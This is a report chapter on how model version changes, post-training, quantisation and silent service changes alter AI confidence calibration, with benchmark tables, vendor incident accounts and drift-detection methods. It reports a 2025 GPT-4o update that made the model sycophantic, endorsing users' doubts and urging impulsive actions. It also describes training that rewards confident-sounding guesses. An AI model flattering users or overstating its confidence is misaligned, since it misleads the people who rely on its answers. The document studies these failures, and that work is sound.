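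The trade may be worth making because the officer now reads 10 answers instead of 40, but a headquarters that compared only accuracy would not know it had made one. The Brier score improves too, because the new version gets more answers right and gives most of them a high mark. ECE gets worse, but it reflects only the overconfidence. A perfectly calibrated version that marked 90 answers at 90% would have an ECE of 0 and still leave nine errors unread. To see the whole effect, staff have to count the errors above the cut-off they use. They also need more than 100 questions, since a calibrated version would get 12 or more of 90 answers marked at 90% wrong about one time in five by chance.

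### How post-training changes confidence

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. It gets its best expected score by giving each candidate token its true probability, so this stage directly rewards calibration. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems, largely by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. These rewards usually don't depend on whether the model's probabilities are accurate.

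OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's calibration before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 to 0.074. OpenAI took the model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters, so these figures don't directly describe a model that writes "90% confident". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that reports on later models have not included such comparisons.

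Part of the cause is how developers train models on human preferences. People compare answers, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the main model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe research from 2025 which found that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right. The main model can therefore raise its score just by sounding more confident.

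Reasoning models also train on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In its simplest form, a right answer scores one point, while a wrong answer or declining to answer scores zero. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence therefore scores the same as one given with 30% confidence. A model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing instead of declining, so training teaches it to guess.

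*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) followed models through this kind of training and found that their confidence rose and their overconfidence got worse. The models were poorly calibrated even before the training. Every base model in the study had an ECE above 0.3 on a set of maths benchmarks, so the excellent calibration of the pretrained GPT-4 on exam questions does not extend to all models and tasks. Existing methods that train for accuracy and calibration together could not fix the overconfidence without noticeably lowering performance.

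Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite two other studies in which reinforcement learning made calibration worse, and describe a possible remedy. The developer prompts the model to estimate its chance of solving a problem, runs it on that problem many times, and rewards estimates close to the share of runs that succeed. If the model solves a problem in six runs out of ten, an estimate of 60% earns the highest reward. The method needs an outside source of correct answers, which exists for maths problems but often not for intelligence questions.

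Reinforcement learning does not always make stated confidence less reliable. In the life-table test described earlier, the reasoning models' stated confidence tracked difficulty much better than the chat models' did. The net effect depends on the rewards the vendor chooses, which customers rarely see. A vendor can also redo post-training without repeating pretraining, so stated confidence may differ greatly between two versions with almost the same factual knowledge.

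### Changes that need no retraining

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three effort levels on ConfidenceBench, their test of 200 unpublished questions. The Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard level and 0.121 at high effort, while accuracy stayed between 74.9% and 76.6%. A developer who turned the effort down to save money would probably notice no loss of accuracy but might get less reliable confidence estimates. The evidence is modest, because the low-effort score had a standard deviation of 0.016 between runs.

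Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer digits so the model can run on cheaper hardware. The rounding slightly changes the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities. If one of two possible answers scores 2.2 points higher than the other, the standard formula gives it a probability of 90%. If rounding narrows the lead to 2.0, the probability falls to 88% and, under the officer's rule, the officer now has to read that answer. A shift this small matters little for one answer, but it could add a lot to the officer's reading if many answers sit just above the cut-off.

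Customers can't easily tell how much of a change between model versions comes from quantisation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared successive versions of models that grade essays, all on one commercial hosting platform. Quantisation or batching (processing several requests together) could have contributed to the differences, and the study's design could not separate such effects from those of new weights.

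New instructions can change calibration while the weights stay exactly the same. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, had ten commercial models judge whether pieces of text were faithful to their sources and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The test had 2,700 examples from nine collections, including news summaries, meeting notes and answers to experts' questions. Hsiao then added a warning that the model had been consistently overconfident in the past. The average calibration error fell by 4.5 percentage points in the five older models and by 3.6 points in the five newer ones. (This measure is a form of ECE that puts an equal number of answers in each band.)

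Hsiao put the warning in the request, but a vendor or contractor could add a similar sentence to the system prompt, or remove one. Before the warning, the ten models' calibration errors ranged from 8.0% to 17.7%, so a change of about four points is large. If an organisation tested its aid with the sentence in place and someone later deleted it, the aid in use would be noticeably worse calibrated than the one tested.

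### What tests of successive versions show

ConfidenceBench includes several versions from the same vendors. Each model answered all 200 questions three times, and the table gives the averages.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 |
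| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

The Brier score improved at every step in the Opus, Sonnet and Gemini Pro lines, and it halved between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The move from Opus 4.1 to 4.5 looks a little like the officer's example, because accuracy and the Brier score improved while ECE rose slightly.

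Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is the exception. Its Brier score of 0.367 was the worst of the 15 models and much worse than those of both 2.5 models in the table. Nearly all its confidence ratings were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its high-confidence answers were right barely more often than its low-confidence ones. The cut-off would therefore give little protection against errors to an officer who passed high-confidence answers unread.

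ffrench-Constant and colleagues did not test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so this result does not show that Google's Flash-Lite line deteriorated. Flash-Lite models are small, and in this study the larger model in each generation consistently had the better Brier score, so size probably explains part of the result. But a customer who moved from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.1 Flash-Lite, expecting the newer, cheaper model to be at least as reliable, would have got a much less reliable one.

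The same update can improve calibration on one task and worsen it on another. Hsiao's faithfulness test included the three Sonnet versions that appear in ConfidenceBench, and the two tests differ on whether calibration improved from one version to the next.

| Calibration error | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidenceBench | 0.169 | 0.110 | 0.096 |
| Faithfulness test, plain prompt | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.102 |
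| Faithfulness test, prompt with added instructions | 0.059 | 0.033 | 0.081 |

On ConfidenceBench, each version was better calibrated than the last. On the faithfulness test with a plain prompt, each was slightly worse calibrated than the last, though accuracy hardly changed. When the prompt included the overconfidence warning and asked the model to argue both sides before deciding, Sonnet 4.5 was the best calibrated of the three and Sonnet 4.6 the worst. Some of the differences are only about a percentage point, and Hsiao ran statistical tests on the differences between prompts but not between versions. Still, the ConfidenceBench results would not have predicted those on the faithfulness test.

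Calibration also varied among OpenAI's models on the faithfulness test, and some newer models did worse than older ones. With the plain prompt, the calibration error was 9.7% for GPT-5.2 and 12.7% for GPT-5.4. With the fuller prompt, it was 7.6% for GPT-5.2 and 9.1% for GPT-5.4, compared with 4.1% for GPT-4o and 4.4% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, was better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Pro with both prompts, as it was on ConfidenceBench.

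The fuller prompt reduced calibration error in all ten models, but its effect on accuracy differed between older and newer models. Hsiao measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success on faithful texts and its success on unfaithful ones, which fell by 1.8 points on average in the older group and rose by 0.7 points in the newer group. Hsiao calls the groups "pre-2025" and "post-2025", but the older one includes models that came out in 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a model's release year does not reliably predict how it will react. An organisation that had tried such a prompt on an older model and rejected it would have reason to try it again after an update. One that adopted it on a newer model would have to recheck accuracy before going back to the older version.

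The best source of confidence can also change between versions. Hsiao compared verbalised confidence with a score built from token probabilities, using OpenAI models that supply both. Hsiao measured how well each score agreed with human ratings of summaries, and how much that agreement depended on whether the quality being rated was fairly objective or a matter of taste. The token-based score was steadier across the two kinds of quality for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while verbalised confidence was steadier for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

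Sometimes an update removes the data from which an aid computes its confidence, as when Google withdrew token probabilities from Gemini. According to Hsiao, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned these probabilities for up to 20 candidates, GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned up to five in some configurations. An aid that relied on them would need a new method after some of these updates, and 90% confidence under the new method may not mean the same as 90% under the old one.

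### How much of an improvement comes from accuracy?

Better accuracy can improve a calibration score even when a model assigns confidence exactly as before. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show this with a model that gives every answer the same confidence *q* and has an accuracy of *a*. If the model is overconfident, then:

ECE = *q* − *a*

A model that assigns 95% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25. If its successor also assigns 95% to every answer but is right 85% of the time, the ECE falls to 0.10. The successor is more accurate, but its confidence scores still don't help users tell its correct answers from its errors.

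Yang and colleagues separate the two effects by comparing models as if they had the same accuracy. One of their methods keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Another has both models rate the same pool of candidate answers, so neither benefits from having produced better answers. Their recommended default keeps every answer but weights them differently.

In the officer's example, the old version was right 80% of the time and the new one 85%. To bring the new version's accuracy down to 80%, we count each of its right answers as 0.80 ÷ 0.85 = 0.94 of an answer and each wrong one as 0.20 ÷ 0.15 = 1.33. Among its answers marked 90%, the 78 right ones then count as 73.4 and the 12 wrong ones as 16, so the share right falls from 87% to 82%. Its ECE rises from 0.035 to 0.074, and its Brier score rises from 0.126, which was better than the old version's 0.145, to 0.162,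 which is worse. Yang and colleagues call this a ranking reversal.

Such reversals were common in their experiments. They compared small models with large ones from the same family, and models with and without a reasoning mode, on five sets of questions and with three sources of confidence. Depending on the setting, adjusting for accuracy reversed the ranking in up to 53% of the comparisons by size and up to 65% of those by reasoning mode. The model with the better unadjusted ECE remained better under all three methods in only 28% of 120 comparisons. All the models were open-weight, and none of the comparisons was between successive versions of a commercial model, so these rates may not apply to a vendor's update, although the same arithmetic applies whenever an update changes accuracy.

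If a model gave every answer the same confidence, a gain in accuracy alone could reduce ECE by at most the size of the gain. In the ConfidenceBench results, accuracy rose by 13 points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro and ECE fell by 11, so better answers alone could account for the whole improvement. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points while ECE fell by 7, so most of that drop must have come from changes in the confidence figures. Sonnet 4.6 had a lower ECE than Sonnet 4.5 despite slightly lower accuracy. Real models vary their confidence between answers, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that some updates improve the confidence figures as well as accuracy.

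The unadjusted figures are the right ones for the officer's current work, because the briefing contains the errors the new version actually makes. The adjusted figures are useful as a warning about harder questions. The reweighting relies on the same assumption as the base-rate formula. If that assumption holds, the adjusted ECE of 0.074 is also an estimate of the ECE if staff moved to harder questions and the new version's accuracy fell to 80%.

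### Changes in behaviour that are not changes in calibration

Some of the most careful comparisons of model versions don't measure confidence. Sunkavalli set out the hypotheses and tests for the essay-grading study before collecting data, then had 12 models each grade 977 Brazilian students' practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The study measured severity, or how harshly a model grades compared with human graders.

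All five version changes in the study shifted severity by more than chance could plausibly explain, with three making the model harsher and two making it more lenient. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient between versions 4 and 4.5, then 133 points harsher in version 4.6. Claude Opus became 19 points harsher between 4.5 and 4.6. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was 71 points harsher than Llama 3.3. If a school had graded the same essays with Sonnet 4.5 and then with 4.6, the grades would have fallen by about three-quarters of the standard deviation of human grades.

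Such a shift would matter to a headquarters whose aid scored reports for urgency and passed on only those above 600. After an update like the one to Sonnet 4.6, many reports that previously scored above 600 could fall below it. But a model can grade harshly and still assign lower confidence to its doubtful grades, so the study doesn't show whether the models' calibration changed.

Correlation with human grades is a poor way to find these shifts, because it doesn't measure how harsh a grader is. All 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, even though the harshest graded 219 points lower on average than the most lenient. Sunkavalli predicted that updates would change harshness but not another measure of agreement, which is partly sensitive to harshness. The prediction failed, because that measure clearly changed in four of the five updates.

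*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (Lee and Wang, 2026) uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean how well simulated survey respondents reproduce the correlations found among real people. The study tested three releases of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 14 pairs of questionnaires. Llama 3 and 3.1 each got the direction of the correlation right in 93% of pairs, and the newer Llama 3.3 in 71%. The test was small and measured a different skill, but here too the latest of the three releases was not the best.

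A change in a model's behaviour after an update can be hard to interpret. The best-known early study of model updates, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023), compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its first draft reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test had detected a change in the default answer, not a loss of mathematical ability. A later draft included composite numbers and reported a fall from 84% to 51%.

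The objection is sound, but a change of default still matters to someone who relies on the answers, and it matters for calibration, which depends on the mix of cases. A model that called every number prime with 98% confidence would look almost perfectly calibrated on a list of primes, but it would be wrong half the time on a list that was half composite.

### Changing vendor

Switching to another vendor's model can change what a confidence figure means more than updating within one model line does. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Each model had to match the answers to the writers' ages and genders and state its confidence. Lee chose the answers because they defy stereotype. The youngest writer, for example, wrote the most formal one. Random matching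 would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Share right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

The most accurate model was nearly the least confident, and the least accurate was the most confident. With a cut-off at 80% confidence, staff would have read almost all of Claude Fable 5's answers and accepted most of DeepSeek V4's without reading them.

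Within each model, stated confidence was only weakly related to whether the answer was correct. The correlation was weakly positive for Claude Fable 5 (0.12), close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and negative for the other three, down to −0.27 for GPT-4o. Lee concludes that stated confidence in this test was a much better indicator of which model had produced the answer than of whether the answer was correct.

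That conclusion is probably too strong for most work, since the study used only three texts. With so few, the correlation for each model largely reflects whether its confidence happened to be higher on the texts it usually got wrong. The results also depended on the prompt. When Lee said that the answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. The study is good evidence that different vendors' models can use the confidence scale in very different ways, but not that confidence is generally useless within a single model.

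The same data contain one of the largest improvements on record between two models from one vendor. GPT-4o, from 2024, was overconfident by 60 points on average, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, was overconfident by one point. Accuracy rose by 38 points and stated confidence fell by 22. GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer in 15 sessions, which GPT-4o never did. But its confidence still didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so on this test it resembles Aid A, which gave every answer the same well-calibrated mark. The newer release date alone doesn't explain the improvement, because DeepSeek V4 is also a recent model.

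## Can users tell that the model behind a service has changed?

When an update comes with a new model name, customers know that something has changed. A vendor can also make a silent change, altering what runs behind a model name without changing the name or telling users. Users may notice a silent change if the answers start to read differently. They are much less likely to notice that answers marked 90% confident are now right 80% of the time, because no single answer looks any different.

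### What a model name fixes

Some model names are aliases, which the vendor can point at a different model. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* says that requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol. Anthropic used to move its aliases to each new release, typically within a week, and its *Models overview* advised customers to use dated names such as claude-sonnet-4-20250514 for real work. A dated name like this is a pinned version, which the vendor offers as fixed.

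Customers can't always tell from a model name whether it is an alias or a pinned version. From the 4.6 generation on, Anthropic's undated names are pinned too, and Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing one. So claude-sonnet-4-6 is fixed, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated release of that version. In May 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API without changing its name. OpenAI announced the update, but staff who didn't read the announcement couldn't have told from the name that the model had changed.

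Pinning a model version only postpones an update, because vendors withdraw old models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, on 2 June 2026 the company gave developers six months' notice that it would remove several image models.

A pinned model name also covers only part of a decision aid. A contractor or another product team may control the aid's system prompt, retrieval and filters. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product, none of which affected the API. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the instruction, but it lowered scores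 by 3% on one test in a broader set run later.

### Two incidents in 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several training changes each looked beneficial but together probably caused the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The company didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle.

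By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In less than a week, OpenAI had used the name GPT-4o for the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again. Anyone who measured GPT-4o's calibration in ChatGPT that Saturday was testing a system that had been replaced by Wednesday. A model trained to please users might well state more confidence in whatever they already believe, but OpenAI's account gives no calibration figures.

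Anthropic's problems with output quality in summer 2025 did not involve a new model. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident report, dates the first fault to 5 August, about four weeks before the company opened the incident. McAllister describes three overlapping faults in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. The third was a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

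Pinning the dated version of Sonnet 4 would not have helped, because the faults were in the serving systems. The share of requests affected depended on where customers bought access. The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The same fault peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

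A fault that affects only some requests can be hard to detect from average accuracy. Suppose answers marked 90% are right 90% of the time on working servers and 60% of the time on faulty ones. If 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers, the overall figure is 89.8%, too small a drop to notice. If 16% do, it is 85%. Individual users could fare much worse than the average, because once one request went to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too. One officer might therefore have received bad answers all morning while colleagues saw nothing wrong.

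Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users' complaints prompted the investigation, though they were hard to interpret because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms.

### Tracking the probability of one token

An automatic check can run every hour without waiting for complaints. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, propose a very cheap one for services that return token probabilities:

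1. Send the same short prompt each time, the single letter "x", and ask for one token of output.
2. Record the log-probabilities (natural logarithms of the probabilities) that the service returns for the likeliest first tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them.
3. Repeat the request many times in each of two time windows, and average each token's log-probability within each window. Repetition is necessary because identical requests give slightly different numbers, depending on the machine and on what else it is processing.
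4. Take the size of the difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens. Call the result *S*.
5. Shuffle the responses from both windows into two random groups and calculate *S* again. Do this many times. If random groups rarely give an *S* as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

Suppose the service returns only two tokens. The average log-probability of "The" falls from −0.5 in the first window to −0.8 in the second, and that of "A" rises from −1.6 to −1.2. The differences are 0.3 and 0.4, so *S* is 0.35. If only three of the 1,000 shuffles in a permutation test reach 0.35, the *p*-value is 0.003 and the service has probably changed.

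One token is usually enough to detect a change because fine-tuning and quantisation typically alter all of a model's weights, which shifts its probabilities even on an unrelated prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered copies of five small open models. Their single-token method separated altered from unaltered copies with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for asking 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for comparing samples of longer text. The margins of error for the first two scores overlap. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 with the single token, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the text samples. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes the weights very little.

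The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. Because they could not confirm what had changed, they replaced the permutation test with a stricter rule. They compared each day with the next and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1.0 means a typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7, so they counted only large shifts. The example above, with an *S* of 0.35, would not have been flagged.

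Even so, the survey found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models. It found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the survey's average rate, we would expect about six in the time it monitored those endpoints, so this is unlikely to be luck. Microsoft's Azure cloud, which also sells OpenAI's models, had two suspected changes on four endpoints, including one on GPT-4o. A headquarters that buys a model through a cloud company therefore can't assume that the developer's record applies to its own service.

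No provider confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius, two of the hosting companies, would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the suspected changes was probably trivial, since the spelling of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not.

The method's main weakness is that few services return the log-probabilities it needs. Only 23% of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned them. Most leading commercial models don't, as described earlier, so organisations can't use the cheapest check on many of the models they are most likely to buy.

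### Many configurations behind one name

Another clue is the system fingerprint, a short code that OpenAI has returned with each response to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026. They sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names, using the same settings and account each time, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

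| Model name | Kind of name | Different fingerprints | Share with the commonest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | pinned | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | pinned | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | pinned | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | pinned | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | alias | 223 | 7.2% |

Even the most stable pinned version had 37 fingerprints in two months. This seems to conflict with the finding of no changes at OpenAI. Both studies included gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Chauvin and colleagues saw no change in it between June and December 2025, but Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 fingerprints a few months later.

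The studies' results may differ because they measured different things or, less likely, because they covered different periods and OpenAI changed more in 2026. A new fingerprint shows that the serving configuration changed, but the change could be only a software patch or a different type of chip, which may hardly affect the answers. Ristea and Mavroudis define a name as unstable if it leads to *materially* different configurations, but they counted codes whose exact meaning OpenAI doesn't publish, so their data can't show which differences were material.

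Log-probability tracking compares averages, so a service that always sent a fifth of its requests to an inferior configuration would look stable. Together, the studies suggest that OpenAI's pinned versions run on a constantly changing mix of systems, but that their average behaviour held steady, at least on one token in 2025. Customers will find this harder to check in future because OpenAI has deprecated the fingerprint and left it out of its newer API.

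### Tests that use only the text

If a service returns only text, customers have to look for changes in the answers. Most research on this concerns substitution, in which a provider secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four open models from that of their quantised versions. Accuracy stayed between about 49% and 52%, no better than chance. Asking the models to identify themselves didn't help either, since they usually gave the correct family name but not their size or whether they were quantised.

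Statistical tests can do better if the auditor has a copy of the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) have the genuine model answer each prompt many times. They score these answers and the service's answer by how predictable the wording is to the genuine model, then check where the service's answer ranks. If the service runs the same model, its answers are equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The method beat earlier tests in their experiments. But honest providers also differ in settings such as temperature, which controls how random the wording is, and a test that tolerates those differences is less sensitive.

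*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) addresses that problem with a test that first adjusts for any shift affecting a whole batch of answers, then counts the individual answers that the genuine model would still have been very unlikely to write. When a provider substituted 10% of answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests. It wrongly flagged honest providers in at most 6.9% of trials. In the study's comparison on short answers, the rank-based test detected nothing once the researchers had set it to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

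The hardest substitute to detect was the one most like an ordinary update. When Qwen3.6-27B replaced its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, in 10% of short answers, the test detected the switch 33% or 42% of the time, depending on who served the older model. On longer answers the rates were 69% and zero. These tests also need the model's weights, so only the vendor can run them on a closed model such as Claude. Customers can compare new answers with saved ones, but that kind of text comparison was the least sensitive of the three methods Chauvin and colleagues tried.

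### Proof from the hardware

Attestation lets customers detect a change from hardware evidence instead of having to infer it. The vendor runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware whose contents the operator can't alter unnoticed. When the system starts, the hardware records a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the weights or serving software changes. The hardware then certifies a key that the system uses to sign its answers. Customers can check that each answer came from a system with the same hash as the one they tested.

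Attestation works only if the vendor cooperates. Cai and colleagues say the vendor needs suitable chips, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, serving software that outsiders can inspect, and a way for customers to verify the hashes. The slowdown can be small. When they tested an 8-billion-parameter model on one chip handling 64 requests at once, throughput fell by 3% and the first token took 16% longer to arrive. The test doesn't show how much a leading model spread over many chips would slow down. Ristea and Mavroudis add that the industry lacks the key-management systems for attestation, and that a vendor who controls the entire process could still cheat.

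Attestation would also reveal more changes than most customers could act on. Judging by OpenAI's fingerprints, the hash might change many times in two months, mostly for harmless reasons. Customers would need a rule for deciding which changes justify a new test.

### On a closed government network

None of these surveys covered closed government networks, where a model runs on machines cut off from the public internet. How much the staff can find out about a model change depends mainly on who controls those machines.

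If an organisation holds the model's weights itself, the model changes only when someone installs an update. Administrators can hash the files, log every change and read the token probabilities directly, so they don't have to rely on the vendor's assurances or cooperation. The organisation's own staff or contractors could still change the service without telling anyone, for example by editing the system prompt.

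If the vendor runs the service inside the network and staff see only a text box, they can tell whether the model has changed little better than the public can. They may even be worse at it, because there are fewer users to complain, and complaints exposed Anthropic's faults. The model may also run on different hardware and behind different filters from the public service of the same name. Calibration results from the public version would then need checking on the closed one.

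### Do silent changes affect calibration?

None of the studies above measured calibration before and after a silent change. Chauvin and colleagues recorded the probabilities of one token after a meaningless prompt, Ristea and Mavroudis recorded fingerprints, and the companies described the quality and tone of answers. There is good evidence that silent changes happen, but only indirect evidence that they disturb confidence figures. The indirect evidence comes mainly from the differences between announced versions and from Hsiao's finding that adding one warning moved calibration error by about four points.

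An alarm from log-probability tracking doesn't show whether calibration has changed. The first token's probabilities might shift a lot while the aid's stated confidence stays as reliable as before, and a small change in how the model words its confidence might not affect the first token. To measure calibration, staff need a stored set of questions with known answers that they can put to the aid again at any time. Chauvin and colleagues describe a project that ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A headquarters could easily afford that, but it would find it harder to write questions that resemble its own work and have answers it already knows.

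## What happens to people who learned to rely on the old version?

People who use a decision aid for months learn which kinds of cases it tends to get wrong. They check its answers on those cases and accept the rest. This understanding of when to trust the aid is called a mental model. An update can suddenly make the mental model wrong, because the new version may make mistakes on different kinds of cases.

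### How a more accurate aid can do more harm

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who decides which patients to enrol in an expensive support programme when they leave hospital. An aid predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will be readmitted. Over a year, the doctor learns to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps accepting the predictions for them.

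With 1,000 patients, the old version makes 50 errors and the new one makes 20. In the worst case, all 50 old errors are in predictions for younger patients, which the doctor checks and corrects, and all 20 new errors are in predictions for elderly patients, which the doctor doesn't check. The number of errors that affect someone's care then rises from zero to 20, even though the total falls.

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the user trusts the aid and the old version was right. A vendor with thousands of customers can't know what each of them trusts, so the researchers also define a compatibility score that needs only the two versions' answers:

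compatibility score = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 85, including only 68 of the original 80.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The score is 68 ÷ 80 = 0.85. The 12 cases that went from right to wrong are called negative flips, and they make up most of the new version's 15 errors.

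A compatibility score of 0.85 is no better than chance here, because the new version is right on 85% of the cases the old one got right and on 85% of those it got wrong. Knowing where the old version succeeded doesn't help anyone predict where the new one will. A compatibility score means little until we compare it with the new version's accuracy.

The score also doesn't account for confidence. Under the officer's 90% rule, a negative flip marked 60% does little damage because the officer reads it, but one marked 95% goes into the briefing unread.

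### An experiment with paid players

Bansal and colleagues built a game to test how updates to an AI affect the people using it. Paid online workers inspected objects on an assembly line for 150 rounds. In each round, an AI called Marvin labelled an object as defective or not, and players could accept the label or press "compute" to get the right one.

| | Accept | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin is right | +$0.04 | $0 |
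| Marvin is wrong | −$0.16 | $0 |

One wrong acceptance cancels four right ones, so accepting everything pays only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. Marvin started at exactly 80%, so to earn anything on average, players had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares. The researchers generated the true labels at random, so nobody could become good at the inspection itself.

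At round 75, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group of players, Marvin's errors stayed among the same kind of object. A second group got a compatible update, meaning one that added no new errors. It limited the errors to some of the objects Marvin used to get wrong, for example only small blue squares instead of all blue squares. The remaining players got an incompatible update, which made Marvin fail on some objects that it used to get right.

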